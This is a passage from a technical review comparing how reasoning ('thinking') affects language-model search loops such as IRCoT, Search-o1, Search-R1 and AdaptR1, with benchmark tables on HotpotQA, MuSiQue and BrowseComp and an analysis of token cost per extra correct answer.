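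The result was different on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The search loop raised the reasoning model's score from 58.1% without search to 61.6%, but the fast model's only from 45.5% to 47.0%. GPQA questions require a lot of reasoning after the model has the facts, unlike most multi-hop questions, which require very little.

Search-o1's extra 2.2 points over the plain loop come from its separate reading step, which extracts evidence. Li and colleagues didn't try that step with the fast model, so their paper doesn't show whether the step needs a reasoning model. QwQ-32B-Preview is also a weak reasoning model by later standards.

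### Search-R1: training the model to search

IRCoT and Search-o1 rely on prompts. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search, using the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. The prompt tells the model to reason in writing each time it receives new information, allows it to search any number of times, and then asks for a short answer. Each search returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

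The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model gets no separate reward for a good query or a useful passage. If a run with two searches ends in the right answer, training makes everything the model wrote in that run more likely, including the queries.

A run contains both text the model wrote and text the search engine returned. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved tokens out of the training calculation, because it makes no sense to train the model to produce the search engine's text. This raised the 7B model's average exact match over seven datasets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

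These are the 7B results on the multi-hop datasets:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no training | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| IRCoT | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 |
| Search-o1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 |
| Trained to reason, no search | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |

The prompted loops did worse than a single search on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Prompting alone apparently isn't enough to make a small fast model run a search loop well. After training, the same model family scored more than three times as high on MuSiQue as it had with a single search, although the training questions came only from HotpotQA and a single-hop dataset, Natural Questions. The number of searches per question rose during training.

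Some of the gain probably comes from answer format. A model rewarded for exact match learns to write only "Skelby", and the prompted models were not trained to do this. The row for training without search gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Jin and colleagues trained that model on the same questions with the same kind of reward, and it stayed far behind.

Search-R1 told every trained version of its model to write out its reasoning, so the experiment can't show that reasoning helps search, although it is often cited as evidence of this. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires training or running the same searching model with thinking on and off.

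### Thinking on and off in a model that searches

*Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) tests two small Qwen3 models with thinking off and on. The table gives exact match in percent (off → on). The single-hop column is the mean of three datasets, and the last column is the mean of all seven.

| Model and method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Single-hop | All seven |
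|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no search | 18.3 → 18.6 | 23.3 → 24.2 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 24.8 → 30.4 | 22.5 → 24.5 | 19.7 → 21.5 |
| 4B, one search | 22.1 → 24.3 | 14.9 → 14.0 | 4.7 → 6.5 | 17.6 → 20.8 | 36.4 → 43.2 | 24.1 → 27.9 |
| 4B, IRCoT | 25.6 → 29.2 | 21.1 → 22.9 | 9.0 → 13.3 | 26.4 → 45.6 | 40.1 → 42.1 | 28.9 → 33.9 |
| 4B, Search-o1 | 27.0 → 28.3 | 19.7 → 22.6 | 8.4 → 12.2 | 23.2 → 40.0 | 42.4 → 39.5 | 29.3 → 31.7 |
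| 4B, Search-R1 | 48.1 → 48.4 | 45.2 → 39.5 | 20.9 → 20.5 | 49.6 → 51.2 | 54.8 → 54.0 | 46.9 → 46.0 |
| 8B, no search | 21.8 → 22.6 | 27.1 → 27.8 | 4.8 → 5.5 | 33.6 → 37.6 | 28.2 → 30.4 | 24.6 → 26.4 |
| 8B, one search | 30.7 → 30.2 | 21.1 → 20.0 | 7.6 → 7.1 | 25.6 → 31.2 | 45.1 → 44.6 | 31.5 → 31.7 |
| 8B, Search-R1 | 50.3 → 48.9 | 48.6 → 44.3 | 23.0 → 21.7 | 54.4 → 52.8 | 56.5 → 55.7 | 49.4 → 47.8 |

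The table leaves out IRCoT and Search-o1 for the 8B model. With thinking off, that model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and it averaged about 9%, far below its score with no search. With thinking on, it averaged about 32%. The gap is due to this malfunction, so the 4B rows give a better comparison.

For the 4B model, thinking helped both prompted loops, IRCoT and Search-o1, on every multi-hop dataset. On single-hop questions, it raised IRCoT's score by 2 points and lowered Search-o1's score by almost 3. The biggest gains were on Bamboogle, but that dataset is so small that 19 points is 24 questions. On the three larger multi-hop datasets, the average gain was about 3 points with either loop, 1 point with a single search, and close to zero with no search.

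This is decent evidence that thinking matters more when the model chooses its own queries, but it comes from one small model. With thinking off, the 4B model may sometimes have got stuck in the same way as the 8B model, only less often. If so, part of its gain would come from following the search format properly.

In the earlier on/off results, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's MuSiQue F1 by 14 points, but in the single-search rows it did nothing for the same model on the same dataset. The search setup helps explain this apparent conflict. Kim and colleagues search all of Wikipedia, where one query will often miss the passage for the second hop, and thinking can't recover a passage that the model never receives.

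### Why thinking didn't help Search-R1

Search-R1 is the exception in the table. With thinking on, its average fell by 0.9 points at 4B and 1.6 at 8B. Most of the multi-hop loss is on 2WikiMultihopQA, where scores fell by 5.7 and 4.3 points. The 4B model gained a little on HotpotQA and Bamboogle. Reinforcement learning produces a somewhat different model each run, so a drop of 1 or 2 points in the average is weak evidence that thinking did harm, though better evidence that it didn't help.

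Kim and colleagues found that a model trained with thinking on ran fewer searches per question and spent many more tokens on reasoning than one trained with thinking off. They doubled the maximum length of the reasoning in case the model was running out of room. It used the extra length for more reasoning and did no better.

Raising the token limit didn't help because the model was missing evidence. It would have helped if the model had been cut off in the middle of useful work. On the Halvern question, a model that has found only passage A can reason for 2,000 tokens or 4,000 and still be unable to work out where Tollan was born, but one more query would find the answer. The reward does little to change this behavior because it depends only on the final answer, with no penalty for long reasoning and no bonus for a useful search. Kim and colleagues also allowed at most three turns, so on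 a question with three or four hops, each search the model skips greatly reduces its chance of finding all the evidence.

With thinking off, Search-R1 probably still writes a few sentences of reasoning between searches, because its standard prompt requires written reasoning after each new piece of information. If so, the comparison is between short and long reasoning, and short reasoning was enough for a model that has learned to search.

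Training a model to search had a much larger effect than turning thinking on. The 4B Search-R1 model scored 46.9% with thinking off, while the best prompted loop scored 33.9% with thinking on. Some of that difference will again be due to answer format.

The search tool also affects accuracy. Kim and colleagues' own method lets the model write short programs instead of single queries. A program can run a keyword search and a search by meaning, merge the results, rank them again and show the model only the best few. Trained this way with thinking off, the 4B model averaged 51.5%, higher than any of the 8B baselines. On MuSiQue it scored 25.8%, against 20.9% for Search-R1.

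### Deciding when to search

If a reasoning model tends to think when it ought to search, another component could watch the reasoning and step in. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, built such a system in April 2026. A small classifier splits the chain of reasoning into steps, which average 127 tokens, and the system scores each step for uncertainty:

uncertainty = 0.40 × U₁ + 0.35 × U₂ + 0.25 × U₃

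- U₁ comes from asking the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its current conclusion is factually correct.
- U₂ is high when the names in the step have ambiguous or thin coverage in the document collection.
- U₃ is high when three alternative continuations of an important step disagree.

A second small network determines whether to search, based on this score, the question, the reasoning so far and the earlier searches. Its training reward is the F1 of the final answer minus a penalty for each search and for the time taken. For each search, the system pauses the model at the end of the step, adds the relevant sentences from the results, and resumes the model.

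In one example, the question is who directed the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. The model produces the year with enough confidence that the system doesn't search for it. The system searches when the model names the film, and again for the director. IRCoT runs four searches on the same question, some for facts the model could have supplied without searching.

These are the MuSiQue results with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model:

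| Method | F1 (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7 | 0 |
| One search | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 |
| Same system, searches at random steps | 62.7 | 1.8 |
| Guo and colleagues' system | 71.2 | 1.8 |

The random version runs as many searches as the full system but scores 8.5 points less, so timing accounts for much of the gain. The full system's lead over IRCoT grows with the number of hops, from 3.2 points on two-hop questions to 8.4 on four-hop questions. Guo and colleagues trained the system on MuSiQue, which gave it an advantage, but a version trained on HotpotQA still beat IRCoT, with a score of 68.9%.

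The paper doesn't test a comparable fast model, so it can't show whether reasoning matters. Its only model without reasoning training is Self-RAG, which runs on the much older Llama-2-13B and scored 61.9%. A current fast model with well-timed searches might do as well as the reasoning model, or much worse.

Its absolute scores are also hard to believe. Without search, the 32B model got 41.2% exact match on MuSiQue, while QwQ-32B-Preview got 9.0% in the Search-o1 study and Qwen3-32B got 8.6% with thinking on in the LiR³AG study. MuSiQue is the hardest of the three main Wikipedia datasets in every other comparison here, but in Guo and colleagues' results it is easier than HotpotQA by exact match. They may have used different questions or more lenient scoring. The comparisons within their table are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

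### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

Poudel and colleagues rate HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue as only moderately demanding of a search loop, because a system can often fetch all the relevant documents in advance. They rate BrowseComp as highly demanding. This OpenAI benchmark has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find. One question asks for a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who has a doctorate. The answer is an article on the science of bread. No single clue works as a search query, so the model has to propose candidates, check each against the clues and discard most of them.

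BrowseComp runs on the live web, which changes and may contain leaked answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs 830 of its questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. People checked that the collection supports every clue, and each question comes with about 76 distractor documents. *CORE* (November 2026), a search system, uses this set and two related ones, one of which pairs 57 of the questions with a web collection of 400 billion tokens.

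The first BrowseComp-Plus scores, from models released in 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 55.9% with a keyword search engine and 70.1% with a better one, so changing the search engine alone added 14 points. A 32B version of Search-R1 scored 3.9%. Training on Wikipedia questions that need two or three searches evidently doesn't prepare a model for this task, although GPT-5 was also a far stronger model. Chen and colleagues found that the more accurate models they tested generally ran more searches.

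On the original BrowseComp, scores have risen above 90%. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, had these at the top of its list in October 2026:

| System | Score (%) | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2 | Four agents working in parallel |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | One agent, best score at any effort |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2 | Maximum effort, older history condensed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | Maximum effort, up to 10 million tokens |
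| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | One model |

All of these are reasoning models, and the listed scores are mostly for the highest effort setting. The scores show that reasoning models can do this task extremely well, but not how much of that performance depends on reasoning, because the list has no runs of the same systems with thinking off or at low effort. The closest comparison is a second score for Claude Opus 5, 90.2% at an unreleased effort setting, but it is too close to the maximum-effort score for us to learn much from the difference.

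Limiting a model's searches greatly lowers its score. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested BrowseComp with a cap on search turns. With one turn and high effort, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.4% or 30.8%, depending on the search provider, which is about a third of its score with a 10-million-token budget. The two tests also used different effort settings, but high effort clearly didn't make up for the missing searches.

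Of the tests described so far, only the one on SealQA's hardest questions varies effort in models that run their own searches. In that test, two 2025 models showed no reliable gain from more effort. It is still unknown whether a late-2026 model would score much lower on BrowseComp at low effort.

### Why scores from different systems can't be pooled

Poudel and colleagues, who reviewed this literature in October 2026, decided against comparing the average published scores of reasoning and fast systems. Published systems differ in model size, training data, search tool, copy of the web or Wikipedia, choice of questions and number of searches allowed, so the averages would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of reasoning.

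The size of the problem is easy to see from the three methods above, because several teams have run each of them. These are exact-match scores in percent:

| Method | Study | Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 7.2 |
| IRCoT | Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 30.1 | 13.5 |
| IRCoT | Guo and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56.2 | 58.3 |
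| Search-o1 | Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7 | 5.8 |
| Search-o1 | Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| Search-o1 | Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Search-R1 | Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3 | 19.6 |
| Search-R1 | Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 50.3 | 23.0 |
| Search-R1 | Guo and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.8 | 59.1 |

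IRCoT's MuSiQue score varies by a factor of eight between studies, so comparing scores from different studies can't show whether reasoning models search better. Comparing the IRCoT rows from Jin and Guo would suggest that reasoning models are vastly better at searching, while comparing Search-R1 with thinking off in Kim's study against Search-o1 in Li's would suggest that thinking hurts performance on both datasets.

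BrowseComp has the same problem even when the model stays the same:

| Model | Change in set-up | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Condensing old history → discarding it | 69.0 → 78.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One agent → several | 88.0 → 93.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | One agent → several | 74.9 → 78.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one search turn | One search provider → another | 23.7 → 33.7 |

The first three rows come from Steel.dev and the last from OpenRouter. A long search produces more text than fits in a model's context window, so developers have to decide what to discard, and that decision changed Qwen3.5's score by almost 10 points. The difference is smaller in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open model, which gives 66.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions when the model discards its old history and 68.5% with several agents.

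Studies also score answers in different ways, and readers can mistake the effects of a system's training for those of its design. If a system with a new search loop was also trained on better data, a reader may credit the loop with a gain that came from the data.

Poudel and colleagues collected comparisons from within single studies, where the researchers changed one component and kept the model, search tool and questions the same. One of the largest effects came from adding a component that judges the evidence during the search, which raised exact match on HotpotQA by 15.8 points in a system called S2G-RAG. Poudel and colleagues found no matched comparison that isolates the source of the evidence, such as the open web against a fixed collection. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google and 70.1% with the BrowseComp-Plus collection, which is close to such a comparison, but the search engine changed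 along with the documents.

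## What the extra reasoning costs and when to use it

Extra reasoning adds tokens, delay and expense, but not in equal proportion. A model can write six times as many tokens for less than twice the price.

### Tokens, delay and price

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B wrote about six times as many tokens per question in Zhang and colleagues' tests with distractors. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing models in long conversations, reports smaller multiples for two newer models, 3.7 for Gemma-4-31B and 5.5 for Qwen-3.6-27B. These multiples depend heavily on how much the model writes with thinking off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiple was 24 on the chemistry questions with gold passages because it wrote only 30 tokens when it answered directly.

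Thinking hardly changes the input. In the conversation tests, both models read about 9,000 tokens in either mode, so their total token use grew far less than their output. Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. The last row assumes a price ratio of five to one:

| | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, thinking off → on | 344 → 1,270 | 372 → 2,050 |
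| Increase in output | 3.7 times | 5.5 times |
| Increase in total tokens | 1.10 times | 1.18 times |
| Increase in price | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |

The same applies to RAG with long passages, where input tokens make up much of the cost. Price also depends on model size. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B with thinking on outscored Qwen3-32B with thinking off, so a small model with thinking on may reach a given score more cheaply.

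Delay depends mostly on output length, because a model reads its input largely in parallel but writes one token at a time. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, Claude's 30 tokens without thinking would take 0.6 seconds, and its 715 tokens with thinking on would take 14 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report about three hours per run for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and half an hour for the standard models. They don't say which of their graphics cards the thinking run used, and each time covers a whole dataset rather than a single answer.

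In the conversation tests, the extra tokens raised the average score over seven benchmarks by only 1.2 points for Gemma and 1.0 for Qwen. The benchmark closest to this task is LoCoMo, where models answer questions, some of them multi-hop, about a very long conversation. Scores there rose by 1.6 points for Gemma and 2.3 for Qwen. On Multi-IF, a test of following instructions, Qwen's score fell from 67.2 to 51.5. Some of its replies may have hit the limit of 4,096 tokens per turn, which could explain the drop and would also mean that the multiples above are too low.

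### The cost of one more correct answer

A more useful figure than the multiple is the number of extra tokens a system spends for each additional correct answer:

cost = extra output tokens per question / increase in the share of correct answers

Astaraki and colleagues' figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on chemistry questions allow four such calculations. The first three use gold passages:

| Change | Extra tokens per question | Gain (points) | Tokens per additional correct answer |
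|---|---|---|---|
| Turn thinking on, plain prompt | 715 − 30 = 685 | 73.27 − 68.13 = 5.14 | 685 / 0.0514 ≈ 13,300 |
| Leave thinking off, add the step-by-step prompt | 910 − 30 = 880 | 81.45 − 68.13 = 13.32 | 880 / 0.1332 ≈ 6,600 |
| Keep the step-by-step prompt, turn thinking on | 2,134 − 910 = 1,224 | 83.22 − 81.45 = 1.77 | 1,224 / 0.0177 ≈ 69,100 |
| Turn thinking on during iterative retrieval | 4,309 − 715 = 3,594 | 86.09 − 84.49 = 1.60 | 3,594 / 0.0160 ≈ 224,600 |

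So on these questions, the step-by-step prompt is the better option to try first. For Claude, it uses half as many tokens per additional correct answer as thinking does, and it gains more than twice as many correct answers. GPT-4o needs even fewer tokens, about 1,200 per additional correct answer. Once Claude is writing out its steps, thinking gains only a little more and uses a very large number of tokens to do so.

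The figures in the last two rows are rough, because gains that small could be due to chance. If the true gain from thinking were zero, no number of tokens would produce another correct answer. If chance had instead hidden 3 points of gain in the third row, each extra correct answer would take about 26,000 tokens, still almost four times as many as the prompt takes.

At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the four rows cost 13 cents, 7 cents, 69 cents and $2.25. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A chemist about to order materials would pay 69 cents to avoid one, while a free search service with millions of users might not.

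The calculation leaves out input tokens. This matters little with gold passages, because both modes read the same text and even a four-hop question comes with only about 750 tokens of evidence. It matters more with iterative retrieval, because each round adds ten new chunks of up to 220 words and the two modes may search for different numbers of rounds. The calculation also leaves out delay and treats all errors alike, although a confident wrong answer usually does more harm than saying that the evidence is missing.

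### Choosing when to think

With the plain prompt, thinking gave Claude about five more correct answers per hundred questions, but the system used thinking on all hundred. If it could have used thinking on only those five, it would have needed about 700 tokens per additional correct answer instead of 13,300. Routing methods are meant to get closer to that figure by sending only some questions to the thinking mode.

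Most such methods, including AdaptThink and AutoThink, decide once per question whether the model should think. Wang, Lu and colleagues (*AdaptR1*, 2026) argue that a model that searches should make that decision at every step. On the Halvern question, the model can search for the original question without thinking, but it may need to think about whether Tollan or Destry designed the library.

AdaptR1, published in May 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to make this choice:

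1. Before each search and before the final answer, the model either writes some reasoning or writes a short marker to skip it.
2. The final answer earns its F1 score as a reward.
3. If F1 is at least 0.6, the model earns a bonus for the steps it skipped.

For answers that pass the threshold, the reward is

reward = F1 × (1 + 0.2 × S)

where S runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the number of skipped steps. A perfect answer earns 1.0 without skipping and up to 1.2 with it. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.5 either way, so the model gains nothing by skipping its way to a bad answer. In the main experiments, skipping the first step counts nine times as much as skipping a later one.

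Wang and colleagues added this to Search-R1 and to Graph-R1, a similar system that searches a graph of linked facts. The averages cover three multi-hop and three single-hop datasets:

| Base system | Thinking tokens per round | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 111.2 → 76.7 (−31.0%) | 43.8 → 50.7 |
| Graph-R1 | 102.1 → 30.9 (−69.7%) | 59.3 → 60.7 |

In the Graph-R1 version, the cut was about 85% on the single-hop datasets and 62% on the multi-hop ones. The model learned to skip about half of the reasoning steps on MuSiQue and all of them on HotpotQA, where its F1 still rose slightly, from 63.6 to 64.4.

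### How much of the reasoning was needed?

On HotpotQA, apparently none of the written reasoning between searches was needed. Kim and colleagues' Search-R1 results support this, since turning thinking on brought no overall gain. But the model may do some of its reasoning in the queries. For example, a search for "birthplace of Ines Tollan" records the first hop just as effectively as a sentence of written reasoning would.

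The savings are also small in absolute terms. Graph-R1 wrote only about 100 tokens of reasoning per round, a few sentences, so AdaptR1 saved about 70. These experiments don't test whether a model could drop a similar share of a reasoning chain of 1,000 tokens or more.

The accuracy gains are less certain than the savings. Each dataset had only 128 test questions, and on each of the three multi-hop datasets AdaptR1 got just three or four more exactly right than Graph-R1. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training five times, F1 on MuSiQue averaged 50.4, above Graph-R1's 48.3 but well below the 53.4 in the main results. The safest conclusion is that skipping reasoning did not reduce accuracy on average.

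The 6.9-point gain over Search-R1 is harder to dismiss, but skipping may not have caused it. AdaptR1 also retrieved text closer to the gold passages. On Natural Questions, its F1 rose by 3.3 points while exact match fell by 4.8. That could happen if the Search-R1 baseline kept its original exact-match reward while AdaptR1 trained on F1.

Wang and colleagues conclude that overthinking happens mainly in the early planning steps. When they weighted early and late skips equally on MuSiQue, the model skipped the first two steps almost every time and the next two only about 4% of the time. But other weightings gave quite different patterns. One that favored early skips produced no skipping, as did equal weighting on 2WikiMultihopQA. What the model learns to skip seems to depend a lot on the training run.

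Those MuSiQue runs also suggest that some reasoning is worth keeping. The three versions that skipped almost nothing averaged an F1 of 51.0, while the one that skipped 97% of its reasoning steps scored 47.4. With 128 questions this is only a hint, but it fits the failures Wang and colleagues describe, where the main problem was questions that require a strict comparison. For example, when asked which of two films had the director who died later, the model skipped the final step and chose the wrong film, while Graph-R1 compared the years and chose the right one.

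In one of the paper's success stories, AdaptR1 probably answered from memory rather than from the evidence it retrieved. The question asks for the birthplace of the man who voices Stan in *South Park*. Graph-R1 reasons at every step and answers "Philadelphia", while AdaptR1 skips two steps and correctly answers "Denver". But none of the passages AdaptR1 retrieved gives the actor's birthplace. The F1-based reward gives full credit for such answers, so a model that learns to skip reasoning may also be learning not to check the evidence.

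Better routing could in principle raise accuracy as well as save tokens. On 2WikiMultihopQA, AdaptR1 and Graph-R1 both answered the same 64 of 128 questions correctly. AdaptR1 alone answered another 15, and Graph-R1 alone another 11. A router that always chose the better system for each question would score 90 out of 128, or 70.3%, compared with 61.7% for AdaptR1 alone. Real routers would gain less, because some of these differences are due to chance and can't be predicted.

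### Reasoning before the search

A system can also use reasoning tokens to expand the query. A language model first writes out what the question involves and what a useful document would contain, and the retriever searches with this longer text. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues tested this in April 2026 (*Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*) with 14 retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches in which the relevant documents may share few words with the question. They measured nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. It is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

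With reasoning written by GPT-4, the average rose from 18.6 to 24.7. Weak retrievers gained the most:

| Retriever | Original query | With GPT-4's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| Contriever (small embedding model) | 11.1 | 22.5 |
| E5-Mistral (large embedding model) | 17.9 | 22.2 |
| Diver (trained for searches that need reasoning) | 29.4 | 32.3 |

The type of question mattered at least as much as the retriever. Scores rose by about 15 points on biology questions, 14 on earth science and 11 on psychology. On competition mathematics and LeetCode programming problems, scores fell by 2 to 4 points, whichever of five language models wrote the reasoning. Abdallah and colleagues explain that those questions are already precise, so the added text mostly dilutes them. The quality of the reasoning also matters, since reasoning from GritLM, the weakest of the five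 models, improved the average by only 0.3 points.

Abdallah and colleagues call the improvement a "free gain" for small retrievers because searching with the longer query took almost no extra time. It added 14 milliseconds for BM25 and 171 milliseconds for E5-Mistral. But the benchmark supplied the reasoning in advance, so these figures appear to leave out the time needed to write it. GPT-4's versions average about 745 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, writing one would take about 15 seconds, roughly a thousand times the delay measured for BM25.

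For some retrievers, adding scores from keyword search is an alternative that takes less computation. It raised SFR-Mistral's result from 18.3 to 23.1 without any language model writing a query, while GPT-4's reasoning raised it to 22.0. But the same combination made strong retrievers worse. ReasonIR, a retriever trained for reasoning, fell from 24.1 to 21.2.

A system could save tokens by searching with the plain question first and adding reasoning only if the results are poor, but the retriever's score for its top result is a weak guide to whether they are. Abdallah and colleagues checked how often a search that found a relevant document in its top ten had a higher score than one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%, and the figure for BM25, the best retriever on this measure, was 60%. They recommend choosing by subject instead, using a small classifier that would add reasoning for a biology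 question but not for a programming problem, though they didn't build one.
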